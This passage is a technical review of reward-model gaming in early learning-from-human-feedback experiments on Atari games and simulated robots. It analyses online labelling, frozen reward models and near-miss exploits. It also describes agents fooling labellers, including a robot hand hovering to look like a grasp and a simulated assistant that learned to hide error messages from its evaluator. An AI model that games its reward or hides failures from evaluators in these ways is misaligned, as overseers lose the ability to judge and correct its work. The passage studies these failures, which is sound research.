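Here $a_E$ is the expert's action, and the margin $m(a)$ is 0 for that action and 1 for every other. Suppose the expert fired, and the network's value estimates are 5.0 for firing and 4.6 for the best alternative. The bracket is then largest for the alternative, at 4.6 + 1 = 5.6, so the penalty is 5.6 − 5.0 = 0.6. Training pushes the two values apart until firing leads by 1 and the penalty is zero. That lead is large compared with the learned rewards, which the team scaled to a standard deviation of 0.05.

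The penalty could restrain gaming in situations that the expert recorded, because an error in the reward model would have to outweigh it there. It does not directly constrain the agent elsewhere. Demonstrations may also help indirectly, because an agent that starts from competent play already earns a fair amount of reward and would gain less from a mediocre exploit than a beginner would.

Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing the penalty out during training. Scores rose in Enduro, where the tester was weak, and fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depends on the recordings. The scores don't show whether the agents in those two games had begun to exploit the reward model or did worse only because the penalty no longer guided them. In such games, the agent depended on the recordings so closely that its scores dropped to zero when the team blanked out the on-screen score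 slightly differently in the recordings and in the agent's own screens.

In some runs, a program also generated labels from the recordings. It paired each clip in the initial comparisons with a random clip from the recordings and marked the recorded one as better. This added 1,000 labels that no human had to make. These labels were harmful in Breakout because the tester had never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it.

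The 2017 agents learned only from fresh experience, but with the new algorithm the 2018 agent kept its last million steps in memory and learned from random samples of them. It recomputed the rewards for each sample with the current reward model. After a correction to the reward model, a remembered exploit therefore lost its reward too, which should have helped the agent unlearn it.

### The scores of 2018

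The 2018 experiments covered nine games. Ibarz and colleagues kept the 2017 set except Space Invaders, for which they had no recordings, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these are hard to explore. The full schedule supplied 6,800 labels over 50 million steps, and reduced schedules supplied 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Each setup with synthetic labels had three runs. Human contractors labelled only runs that used recordings and followed one of the two largest schedules.

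The table gives average scores for agents trained with recordings, automatic labels and the full schedule of synthetic labels. It also gives the scores of the same algorithm trained on the true score, and the expert tester's average scores.

| Game | Learned reward | True score | Learned as share of true | Expert tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 79% | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 27% | 38 |
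| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 62% | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 33% | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 65% | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | (higher) | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 122% | 72,415 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 64% | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 4% | 74,374 |

Agents trained on the true score received it at every step, while agents trained on the learned reward had labels for less than 1% of their steps. Despite this disadvantage, the learned-reward agents did better in Pong and Private Eye. They also beat the tester's best score in Pong and Enduro, which they couldn't have done by imitation alone.

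Agents trained with both labels and recordings outscored those trained by pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six games they did so on every label schedule. The recordings helped most in games that are hard to explore. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and more labels didn't help in Hero. In Qbert, an agent with recordings and the fewest labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no recordings. Recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Enduro agents did worse with recordings because the tester drove poorly and the agents had to learn to drive differently.

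### How large the networks were and how long they trained

Both Atari teams used the same layout for the reward model. Its input is four successive screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, reduce the input to a 7 by 7 grid with 16 numbers in each cell, or 784 in all. A layer of 64 units then feeds a single output, the predicted reward.

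The appendices give enough detail to count the weights. If the filters stop at the edge of the image, the total is 64,513, with 3,152, 6,416, 2,320 and 2,320 in the four convolutional layers, 50,240 in the layer of 64 units and 65 in the output.

The reward model for the robots was smaller still, with two layers of 64 units. It had 64 weights for every number in its input, plus 4,289. The hopper's observation has 11 numbers and its action has three, so its reward model had 5,185 weights, or about seven per label when trained on 700 labels. The Atari model had about twelve weights for each of its 5,500 labels. Both teams had good reason to guard against overfitting because their models had so many more weights than labels.

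The Atari agents were much larger than their reward models. The 2017 policy followed a design that DeepMind had published for Atari in 2015, which has about 1.7 million weights, most of them in one layer. That is 26 times as many as one reward model. The 2018 agent used a version with two branches at the end, which usually has about 3.3 million. Counting weights is a crude way to compare networks that do different jobs, but the agents didn't lack capacity relative to their reward models. If the agents' small size kept them from gaming those models, it must have been because a few million weights can't hold the more elaborate exploits at all.

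The Atari runs lasted 50 million steps in both years, the normal length for an Atari agent at the time. At 15 steps a second, this is about 926 hours, or nearly 39 days, of continuous play. The 2017 agents hadn't finished learning when their runs ended. Christiano and colleagues had set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the policy, to fall steadily to zero at 80 million steps, so at 50 million it was still three-eighths of its starting value. The agents might have found exploits in the remaining 30 million steps, though in 2018, 50 million steps were enough for agents to exploit the reward model in some games once it was frozen.

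### What a low score can mean

A low hidden true score can be a sign of gaming, but it can have many other causes. In Breakout, the 2018 average of 85 was barely a quarter of what the same algorithm achieved with the true score, but it was more than double the tester's average and slightly above the tester's best game, 79. Ibarz and colleagues found that the result depended greatly on whether an agent happened to discover tunnelling. Missing that strategy is different from finding a way to collect reward for bad play.

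Seaquest looks worse, with 500 points against 12,400. The player steers a submarine that must surface for air, and the 2018 agents never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to their task setup, which replaced the end of the game with a small penalty. An agent that stayed down gained more from the extra shooting than it lost to the penalty. The comparisons also failed to convey how many more points the game awards for bringing rescued divers to the surface than for shooting. The agent was thus mostly pursuing the reward its designers had given it. An outsider who saw only the two scores could easily have blamed errors in the reward model.

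In 2017, contractors judging Seaquest clips had instructions to treat running out of air as very bad, and OpenAI reported that agents trained on human feedback had learned to value oxygen. The instructions did not guarantee that result, because the 2018 contractors judged clips in the same general way and their agent did not learn to resurface.

The learning algorithm can also change a score several-fold. Ibarz and colleagues compared their agents trained without recordings, on 6,800 labels, with the 2017 agents, trained on 5,500 synthetic labels. The newer agents scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the older ones scored 0, and 100 in Breakout against 20. But they scored only 3,000 in Beam Rider against 10,000, and 5,800 in Qbert against 13,000. The reward models had the same layout, so much of the difference probably comes from how each algorithm explores and learns. One algorithm might also be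 better at finding errors in the reward, but poor exploration is enough to explain the zero in Enduro, because random steering seldom overtakes a car.

Private Eye is a more plausible case of reward hacking. When Ibarz and colleagues left out the automatic labels, adding preference labels made the agent much worse than pure imitation. This meets the stricter definition's requirement that the agent end up below a baseline policy, so it is at least a possible case. But many pairs of clips in Private Eye contain no points and so count as ties, which leaves the reward model little to learn from. The agent may have strayed from the expert's route because the predicted rewards were close to noise. To distinguish this from gaming, one would have to check whether the predicted reward rose as the score fell.

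The number of runs also limits the evidence. Suppose gaming spoils one run in ten. There is then a 90% chance that a single run shows no gaming, and a 73% chance that three runs all show none. The 2017 benchmarks included 15 human-labelled runs, one for each robot task and Atari game, and the chance that none of these would show gaming is still 21%. The human-labelled results can therefore rule out gaming that affects most runs, but they provide little evidence about occasional gaming.

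Most of the 2018 evidence comes from synthetic labels, which may not predict what happens with human ones. Synthetic labels did better overall that year, and agents trained on contractors' labels scored clearly higher only in Beam Rider. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform and benchmark for learning from human feedback, reports the opposite. It compares 2,000 crowd workers' labels per Atari game with the same number generated by a program. Its agents learned offline, from a fixed collection of recorded play, so they couldn't discover errors in the reward by playing. In Breakout they averaged 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with synthetic ones. In Boxing and Enduro the crowd labels led by about two points, well within the spread between runs. Since which labels work better depends on the game and the method, the rate of reward gaming seen with synthetic labels could be too high or too low for human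 ones.

### Rebuilding the system

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz describes an independent reproduction, done as a side project, that took eight months instead of the planned three and cost about $850 in rented computing. Rahtz used synthetic labels to teach one agent to move a dot to the centre of a square and another to play Pong, and human labels to teach a third to keep level with the other cars in Enduro. The reproduction left out several of the original safeguards. It used one reward model instead of three, picked clips at random, collected labels at a constant rate and didn't allow for random mistakes by the labeller.

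Rahtz ran into bugs and unstable training, but describes no agent that exploited its reward model. Settings that had seemed reliable worked in only one of three repeat runs, even for the moving dot. Rahtz also fixed a mistake in dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The fix stopped the agent from learning altogether, though the reward model predicted labels as accurately as before. When training is this unstable, a poor score in a system's only human-labelled run could plausibly be due to bad luck.

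The absence of gaming is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the omitted safeguards weren't what prevented gaming. In Pong, the predicted reward even seemed to include a small bonus for hitting the ball, although the synthetic labels depended only on points. The agent could in principle have collected that bonus through endless rallies, but it learned to play. Three simple tasks are a weak test, though. In Enduro, the labels ended up covering nearly every position the car could take on the track, and Rahtz wondered whether the reward model had generalised at all or just memorised examples. Rahtz had also cut the race short so that the weather never changed, which removed the backgrounds that had confused the 2017 agent. The agent could therefore reach few situations that the labels didn't cover.

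*DIY RLHF*, a later teaching version of the system by the software company AE Studio, shows both a successful correction and an ambiguous failure. It pauses all training until a person has finished labelling the latest batch, so neither network keeps fitting old data while the labeller is away. When balancing a pole on a cart, the agent learned from one round of labels to keep the pole up, but the cart drifted left. After another round, the drift had almost gone.

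In Pong, the AE Studio agent learned to stay in the lower half of the screen. It hit balls that came there and lost every point in the upper half. In Donkey Kong, the agent set off towards the first ladder and got stuck on the way. AE Studio believed more training would have fixed both problems, but did not test this. That may well be right, but the Pong reward model had possibly learned to overrate the lower half of the screen, in which case more training without new labels would have kept the paddle there.

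## Failures seen while labels were still arriving

Several agents settled on bad behaviour even though new labels kept arriving. Most of these failures came from the labellers or the way researchers set up the task, and only one reported pattern looks like exploitation of the reward model. The cause matters because new labels can correct the reward model's error about a clip, but not if the labeller misjudges that clip every time.

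New labels correct the reward model only when they differ, on average, from its predictions. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, a label pushes the predicted gap between two clips in proportion to $m-p$, the label minus the predicted probability. Suppose the reward model gives a useless trick a 90% chance of beating honest play. If labellers prefer the trick only 10% of the time, the average push is $0.1-0.9=-0.8$, and the trick soon loses its reward. If the trick fools labellers and they also prefer it 90% of the time, the average push is zero, so more labels like these would not change the predicted reward.

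### The grasping hand

The robot hand fooled the labellers by hovering between the object and the camera. This example comes from OpenAI's blog post, not the paper by Christiano and colleagues. The post has an animation and a few sentences but no count of runs or labels, so it is unclear how often the hand did this or for how long. Still, the remedy is consistent with the labellers having been fooled, since the depth lines changed what they could see rather than how many labels they gave.

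Hovering can earn more reward than trying to grasp, even if the labeller suspects a trick. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. When the hand overlaps the object on screen, the labeller thinks a grasp is 80% likely. Hovering and a real grasp look the same from this camera, so both earn 0.8. But if one in ten real attempts visibly knocks the object away, trying to grasp earns 0.72 on average, and an agent that maximises the learned reward will hover.

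Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this reasoning into a general model. Their labeller sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the clip by its expected value under that belief. If the training system assumes that the labeller saw everything, even infinitely many comparisons teach the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks. Suppose that the best-looking policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not the best-looking. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each situation always produces the same observation, the best-looking policy then has at least one of two faults:

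- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent looks better than the truly best policy would, and labellers overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** the agent gives up real value, and labellers underestimate it less.

The hovering hand is an example of deceptive inflation because labellers overestimate it by 0.8 and would never overestimate an honest attempt. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

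Lang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated assistant that installs software while a synthetic labeller reads only the log. If the labeller is too trusting of a log without errors, the assistant learns to hide error messages. If the labeller is too suspicious of a silent log, the assistant may learn to print long reports that nobody wants. They then gave the learning algorithm an exact description of what the labeller saw and believed. In three of four settings, this produced the best policy where the ordinary method had failed, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors. A successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had used the hiding command, so comparisons could not reveal how the labeller valued the command itself.

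*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), a theoretical follow-up, uses the hand as an example. The labeller approved because they believed the hand had grasped the ball. To credit that approval to grasping instead of hovering, the system would need a model of the labeller's beliefs. Even a correct model identifies what the labeller values only if those beliefs vary enough to cover the outcomes that can occur.

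Letting the evaluator see more may be easier. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 automated evaluators on videos of real robots. When the camera missed the decisive evidence, nearly all the evaluators tested this way became worse at telling progress from setbacks, and none could report that the evidence was insufficient. The five that could take several cameras as separate inputs all did better with a poor main view plus two others than with one good view. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, reduced deception in language-model agents by adding a monitor that reads the full record of an agent's actions.

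The 2017 system discarded pairs marked "can't tell", so an agent was not directly penalised for making its behaviour hard to see. The guide for the pendulum task partly addressed this by telling labellers to prefer a pendulum they could see was up over one they couldn't see. Christiano and colleagues also removed the penalty for large motor forces from the robot benchmarks, because a person watching can't see forces. The benchmark tasks therefore gave agents less opportunity to fool a labeller than a typical real task would.

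### Labellers who wanted something else

In 2018, agents trained on contractors' labels did clearly worse than agents trained on synthetic labels in three of the nine games: Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues found that in Pong and Breakout the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than scoring points. The reward model learned this preference and sometimes rewarded the agent for dropping the ball, because the game then served a new one that was easy to hit.

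The labellers' mistakes were partly excusable. A clip lasts 1.7 seconds and may not show a point, so clips may differ visibly only in whether the paddle met the ball. The 2017 instructions for Breakout put hitting the ball first, ahead of breaking blocks, and described any clip in which the agent dies as "definitely bad". If the 2018 contractors worked from a similar guide, those who punished deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, and so made the agent passive, were following instructions. A similar guide wouldn't excuse the Pong labels, because the goal in the 2017 guide for Pong was to get the ball past the opponent.

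The dropped ball is harder to classify than the passive agent. A labeller would presumably mark down a clip of the drop and mark up a clip of the easy hit that follows, and the reward model may score both clips the same way. But the drop and the hit can fall in different clips, so the labeller may never see that the agent is trading one for the other. A comparison also doesn't record how much a hit outweighs a drop. Anyone who watched a full minute of play would probably object. Short clips leave out what happens over longer periods, much as the camera view left out depth, and labelling more short clips doesn't fix that.

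More human labels raised the score significantly in Pong, so some of the shortfall there presumably came from random mistakes or too little data, both of which extra labels can fix.

### Reward pits

The contractors also seem to have tried to guide exploration, preferring clips in which the agent appeared to be exploring in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

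Suppose the reward model has learned from labels to give 1 for each step towards a door and 0 for each step away, and it predicts about 0 for the unfamiliar room behind the door. An agent that keeps walking five steps forward and five back can collect a reward of 5 every ten steps indefinitely, but going through the door would end this. If each step away gave −1, the loop would give a total reward of 0. New labels may not teach the model this penalty, because a labeller who sees 1.7 seconds of the hundredth approach can't tell that it isn't the first. The reward model can't distinguish them either, because its input is only four frames.

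Researchers knew about such loops before the Atari work. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that treating people's feedback as a reward often creates cycles an agent can repeat to collect more reward. In the paper's own experiment, people trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares, and rated each step from −50 to 50. In the last round the dog always took the same mediocre route. People gave its first step an average of 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, but −18.3 if it had already been mediocre. They were praising improvement, and an agent that treats such praise as reward has a reason to get worse and then improve again. Comparing two clips avoids part of this problem, because the labeller judges both by the same standard. However, praise for exploring has a similar flaw,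 because a place is new only on the first visit.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, suggest why people's labels nonetheless work well most of the time. They build on evidence that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible play, rather than adding up the reward within it. A network that learned these judgements exactly would give 0 to the best move in every situation and a negative number to all others, so no loop could have a positive total. A real network makes errors, and if these give some loop a positive total, the agent may keep circling. Knox and colleagues studied this in small random environments with synthetic preferences, so it is only a possible explanation for the pits in Atari.

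Human guidance didn't always backfire. The contractors' labels did better in Beam Rider, and Ibarz and colleagues think this was probably because people had rewarded useful intermediate steps.

### The submarine that never surfaced

The Seaquest agent failed to surface for air even when its labels came from a program that read the true score, so labellers who were fooled or didn't follow instructions can't fully explain the failure. The main cause was the removal of episode ends.

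In ordinary training, the agent earns no more reward once a game ends. The 2018 agents valued each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's, so a steady reward of $r$ per step was worth $r/(1-0.99)=100r$. An agent that ended the game would therefore have lost the reward from about 100 steps of shooting, or nearly seven seconds. But the researchers had joined all the games into one endless episode. When the agent ran out of air, a new submarine appeared and the shooting resumed, so the agent received only the small penalty that had replaced the end of the game.

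More labels couldn't remove this incentive because the labels included the small penalty. Consistent with this, Ibarz and colleagues found no clear trend in Seaquest scores as they added labels.

### Temporary drops and noisy labels

Ibarz and colleagues saw signs of exploitation during online labelling. In some runs, the true score dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. They mention this in one sentence and don't say how many runs it affected, how far scores fell or how long the drops lasted.

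The 2018 system spread 6,300 labels over 500 rounds at a falling rate, from about 50 per round at the start to five at the end. By the end, each round's five comparisons showed ten clips, picked at random. At that rate, an exploit that filled 1% of the agent's play would appear about once every ten rounds, or a million steps, while one that filled half of it would appear in about five clips every round. Labelling therefore catches an exploit mainly after it has become common, by which time the score may already have fallen. The system also kept its thousands of earlier labels, which weakened the effect of any late correction.

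The contractors got 5% to 10% of their labels wrong, up to twice the 5% error rate that the training formula allowed for. Random mistakes slow the correction of an exploit only slightly. If one label in ten is wrong, nine labels count against the exploit and one counts for it, a net eight instead of ten. Mistakes probably do more harm by creating new errors in rare situations, where a single wrong label can greatly change the predicted reward.

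To measure the effect of labelling errors, Ibarz and colleagues made the synthetic labeller err at various rates. Errors at the contractors' rate mattered little in most games but significantly lowered the score in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and most pairs should be ties. Suppose 2% of 6,800 pairs contain a point, giving 136 informative labels. A labeller who wrongly picks a winner in 5% of the other pairs adds 333 misleading ones. Random errors partly cancel out, but they can still outweigh so few good labels. The poor result with human labels in this game therefore had at least two causes, label noise and the punishment of deaths, and more labels would help only with the noise.

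### What the agents were able to find

If gaming means exploiting errors in the reward model, these cases barely weaken the finding that it was rare, because only the temporary drops clearly qualify. But someone who wants a task done cares about the result, whoever made the mistake. By that standard the record is much worse, since agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on synthetic ones in three of nine games, even though labels kept arriving throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues could measure those failures because they had the true score. Without it, someone would have had to watch long stretches of play and notice that the agent was dropping balls on purpose.

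The failures also bear on why agents rarely exploited the reward model. The Atari agents had a few million weights and trained for 50 million steps, yet they learned to drop the ball for an easy hit and to repeat pointless movements. Small networks and short training evidently didn't stop them from finding bad behaviour when the reward for it persisted. This favours online labelling as the explanation, because new labels correct the reward model's own errors but not the labellers'. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because a labeller's fondness for hits gives the agent reward every time it touches the ball, while an error in the reward model may give reward only in some rare situation that a small agent would struggle to reach.

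## What happened when the labels stopped

Both teams also trained agents without collecting new labels during training, and some of those agents exploited the reward model. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the start of training. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from a finished run and trained a new agent on it. These two experiments are the most direct tests of online labelling from that period, because they removed it while keeping the games, networks and length of training much the same.

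### All the labels at the start

The 2017 experiment was one of six in which the team changed one part of the system to see how much it mattered. It used synthetic labels, with five runs of each robot task and three of each Atari game. Each robot run had 700 labels, and each Atari run had 5,000, slightly fewer than the 5,500 in a standard Atari run.

A standard Atari run began with 500 labels, all on clips of random play. The experimental runs presumably drew all 5,000 from the same kind of play, since the agent couldn't yet play any better. The reward model therefore had ten times the usual number of labels at the start and nearly the usual number by the end, but none of the labeled clips showed a competent player.

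Christiano and colleagues described the results as poor. They published a learning curve for each task but no table of final scores, and discussed only Pong in the text. They attributed the poor results to the agent visiting different situations as it learns. A reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can lead to what they called "bizarre behavior".

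In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The team doesn't give a count, but with three runs of each game, "sometimes" may mean one or two of them.

The labels on random play probably explain this. An untrained agent loses nearly every point, so many of the clips given to the synthetic labeller show a lost point and hardly any show a won one. If the reward model learns to give −1 for losing a point and 0 for everything else, an agent that wins all 21 points and one that rallies forever both get a predicted reward of 0, though their true scores are 21 and 0. The predicted reward then doesn't favour winning, and it slightly discourages it, because each point won leads to a new serve that the agent might miss.

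On this account, the reward model had failed to learn that winning a point is better than continuing the rally, though it hadn't greatly overrated anything. A few new labels would have corrected that failure, but the labelling had stopped.

The labeller was a program that read the score, so the rallies didn't fool the labeller. The team changed only the timing of the labels, so the ensemble of three reward models and the penalty on large weights were presumably still in place, but they didn't prevent the rallies.

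The cause of the failures in the other tasks is less clear. When people give all their labels early, the reward model never learns what good play looks like, and nobody corrects the errors that the agent finds later. A simulated hopper that moves at random soon falls over, so 700 comparisons of its clips would rarely if ever show steady hopping. An agent trained on such labels could do badly without exploiting anything, because the reward model gave it little guidance. The published curves show only the true reward, so they don't distinguish poor guidance from exploited errors.

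### A finished reward model and a new agent

The 2018 experiment removed the first of these problems. For each of the nine games, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their best run with the full schedule of 6,800 labels. They then trained a new agent from scratch on that model and compared its score after 50 million steps with the scores from online labelling. The frozen model had learned from labels on every stage of play, and one agent had already done well when trained with it.

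The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with online labelling in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from its first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The clearest evidence of gaming from either year is in Ibarz and colleagues' plots for these three games, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score plummeted.

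Ibarz and colleagues concluded that training the agent and the reward model together isn't a problem in itself, because agents trained on a frozen reward model did no better. They also concluded that online labelling is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari, since they found persistent hacking only without it. Leike and colleagues, who reprinted one of the plots, explained that without new feedback, nobody can correct the errors that the agent discovers. They called the evidence preliminary.

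Pong had different results in the two experiments. In 2017, agents trained with only early labels fell into endless rallies. In 2018, agents trained on a frozen reward model also received no new labels, but they had no comparable collapse. The 2018 reward model had learned from labels on good play, which may be the only thing the 2017 model lacked. However, the 2018 agents also used a different learning algorithm and may have learned from expert recordings, and either could help explain the difference.

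Still, it suggests that online labelling helps in two separate ways. As the agent improves, new labels train the reward model on better play, and they also correct whatever error the agent is currently exploiting. Training on better play may have been enough in Pong, but it wasn't in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a new agent could still exploit a reward model that had been trained throughout a successful run.

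This doesn't happen in the toy example with 1,000 bad states. There, about 23 corrections removed every error large enough to attract an agent, because the toy agent always went straight to the most overrated state. The reward model was then safe for any later agent too. A real agent explores only part of a game, and labels correct only the errors it finds, so another agent with a different random start can find others.

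### Rewards for near misses

*Specification Gaming Examples* is a public list of systems that satisfied an objective literally without achieving the intended outcome. Its entries on these agents, credited to Jan Leike, one of the team, describe what the agents had found. In Hero, the reward model rewarded shots that seemed about to hit a spider but barely missed. In Montezuma's Revenge, it gave reward too early, for a move that seemed to lead to grabbing a key but didn't. In Private Eye, it rewarded moves that seemed to lead to capturing a suspect.

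All three errors put the reward just before the success instead of on it. The labels allow this because each one constrains only the total reward over a 25-step clip. If nearly every labelled approach to the key ends with the agent taking it in the same clip, a network that rewards approaching the key predicts the labels as well as one that rewards taking it. Their predictions differ only when an agent approaches the key without taking it, which an agent that is trying to score seldom does. Ibarz and colleagues likewise found that predicted and true rewards matched less closely over short intervals than over long ones. They wrote that this makes the reward model hackable in games where an agent can exploit badly timed rewards.

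A near miss pays because the agent can repeat it. Once the agent has taken the key, the key is gone. Suppose the approach earns 1, the agent can repeat it every 20 steps, and each step's reward counts for 99% of the previous step's. Endless near misses are then worth

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99^{20}} \approx 5.5$$

If proper play earns a reward of 1 only every 200 steps, its discounted return is $1/(1-0.99^{200})\approx 1.15$, far below the 5.5 from near misses. If it earns 1 every 20 steps, its return is also 5.5, so near misses have no advantage.

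This may explain where gaming appeared. The three games that collapsed were the three the team added in 2018 because they were hard to explore. None of the six games carried over from 2017 collapsed. If three of the nine games had failed at random, the chance of it being those three would be 1 in 84. Nobody predicted the pattern, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that the game matters as well as the labelling.

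During online labelling, even the synthetic labeller could have corrected such an error. It would rarely compare a near miss with a real success, because successes are rare in these games. It would usually compare the near miss with another clip in which nothing happened, and label the pair a tie. Suppose the reward model rated the near miss higher by 2, which means it predicted an 88% chance that the near miss would be preferred. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, a tie would then produce a loss gradient of $0.88-0.5=0.38$ with respect to the gap, so training would shrink the gap. The correction would also take effect quickly, because after every round the system retrained the reward model on 6,250 batches of 16 labels, enough to use each label more than a dozen times on average even at the end of a run.

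Ibarz and colleagues compare this process to adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that fool a network and then train the network on them. Here the agent finds the inputs that fool the reward model, and a labeller can mark them as soon as they make up a significant part of the agent's play.

### What else the frozen test changed

The collapses count against two of the four explanations, at least in their simplest form: that small networks and short training runs were enough to prevent gaming. The new agents presumably had the same networks as the online agents and trained for the same 50 million steps, yet they gamed the reward model in three games. A larger network or a longer run might still have made the gaming worse, or caused it in the other six games.

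Short training may still help explain why agents rarely gamed the reward model, if length is measured by the time spent on each version of the model. With synthetic labels, an online agent trained for 50 million steps in total but only 100,000 on any one version. The new agent trained on a single version for all 50 million steps, 500 times as long. Online labelling may work partly by changing the reward model before the agent has had time to learn a complicated exploit. If so, the two explanations overlap, because frequent updates keep training on each version short.

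Retraining the reward model might help prevent exploits even without new labels. While fitting the model, the system added random noise to the images and switched off parts of the network at random, so the model's errors in situations no label covered could change from round to round. An exploit that earned high reward in one round might not in the next. Freezing the reward model stops both the labelling and these changes. Separating their effects would require retraining the model on its old labels while the agent trained, which the 2018 test didn't do. The reward model in the 2017 experiment may have continued to refit its early labels, but the team doesn't say whether it did.

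The test also replaced the agent. In online training, the agent and its reward model develop together, so the latest labels cover the agent's current play. A new agent has to go through all the earlier stages with a reward model taken from the end of another agent's run. The 2018 system kept its old labels, so the frozen model should have learned something about those stages, but the new agent could have developed differently. A cleaner test would freeze the reward model partway through a run and let the same agent continue, but neither team reports one.

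Ibarz and colleagues also don't state whether the new agents learned from the expert's recordings, or whether they were penalized for departing from the expert's actions, as agents in the ordinary runs were throughout training. The new agents probably did learn from the recordings at some point. With labels alone, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, so without recordings the new agents would have had little score to lose, yet the plots show their scores plummeting.

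If the penalty stayed on, the result is more impressive, because the agents gamed the reward model despite it. If the team switched it off, that may have caused some of the fall in scores, since phasing out the penalty lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye even with online labelling. But an agent that had only lost the penalty's guidance would have had no obvious way to increase its predicted reward so much. The near misses also show that the agents had found specific errors in the reward model.

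The test used one reward model per game, taken from the highest-scoring run. This probably favoured the frozen models, since a good run is more likely to have produced a good reward model, but three of the frozen models still failed. A run can also score best by luck. In Breakout, for example, the score depended on whether the agent happened to discover tunnelling, and a new agent doesn't inherit that discovery.

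Testing one reward model doesn't show how often a game's reward models can be exploited. If half of all reward models for Qbert were exploitable, a test of one would find no problem half the time. If the nine models are treated as a random sample, three failures are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 70% (the 95% confidence interval). Only repeated tests, like those in later studies of frozen reward models, can narrow this range.

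The labels in this test were almost certainly synthetic, since the team chose the best of several runs and each setup with human labels had only one. Synthetic labels make the cause of the gaming easier to identify, because a program that reads the score can't label a near miss as a hit. A person watching a 1.7-second clip could make that mistake, particularly if the clip ends just as the shot reaches the spider. A reward model trained on human labels could therefore repeat the mistake and be harder to correct.

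None of this explains why the agents' performance didn't collapse in the other six games. They trained for 50 million steps with no new labels, so online labelling can't be the only thing that prevented gaming there. But labelling had produced the reward models, so the result doesn't mean that the agents could have done without it. Mild gaming may also have occurred in those games but been too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

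### How many labels the agents received

Online labelling worked even though people saw little of what the agents did. Each label covers two clips of 25 steps, so 6,800 labels cover at most 340,000 of an agent's 50 million steps, or 0.7%. The 5,000 early labels in the 2017 experiment covered 0.5%, and the 5,500 in a standard run covered 0.55%. Those two runs differed almost entirely in when the labels were collected.

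The published schedule shows how thin the labelling became. After the initial 500, the remaining 6,300 labels arrived at a rate that fell with the number of completed steps, $T$. Their total fixes the constant $c$, the number of labels per step at the start:

$$6{,}300 = c\int_0^{5\cdot10^7}\frac{5\cdot10^6}{T+5\cdot10^6}\,dT = c\cdot 5\cdot10^6\ln 11$$

The table gives the resulting number of labels per round of 100,000 steps, which is an hour and 51 minutes of play.

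| Steps completed | Labels per round | Play that the labeller sees | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 2 min 55 s | 2.6% |
| 5 million | 26 | 1 min 28 s | 1.3% |
| 20 million | 11 | 35 s | 0.5% |
| 50 million | 5 | 16 s | 0.2% |

Half of these labels arrived in the first 11.6 million steps. Only a quarter arrived during the second half of training, when the agent was most skilled.

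Human labels came less regularly. Contractors labelled about every six hours, and the agent played the equivalent of 22 hours between sessions. If they kept to the full schedule, the first batch had about 565 labels and the last about 58. At the team's assumed rate of 750 labels an hour, the last batch would have taken less than five minutes.

Such sparse labelling can work because the system picks clips at random from the agent's recent behaviour. A label bears directly on an exploit when only one clip in the pair shows it. If the exploit appears in a fraction $f$ of clips, the probability that exactly one clip in a random pair shows it is $2f(1-f)$. When the exploit appears in 10% of clips, this is 18%, so five labels give about one correction per round. When it appears in half of them, they give two or three. If the clips were instead drawn from everything an Atari game can show, five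 labels would almost never involve the exploit.

The formula also shows when online labelling should fail. If an exploit takes over 99% of clips before anyone labels it, only 2% of pairs are useful, the same share as when the exploit filled 1% of clips. The labels must arrive while the agent is still doing other things. This is a reason to expect more trouble from agents that learn faster, unless labelling speeds up too.

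The smallest of the reduced schedules had 1,133 labels, covering 0.1% of the agent's steps, and by the end fewer than one new label arrived per round. Ibarz and colleagues report no persistent hacking under the reduced schedules either, though they don't describe checking each of those runs for it. The labels that seem to have prevented gaming were always sparse, though they were timely and relevant.

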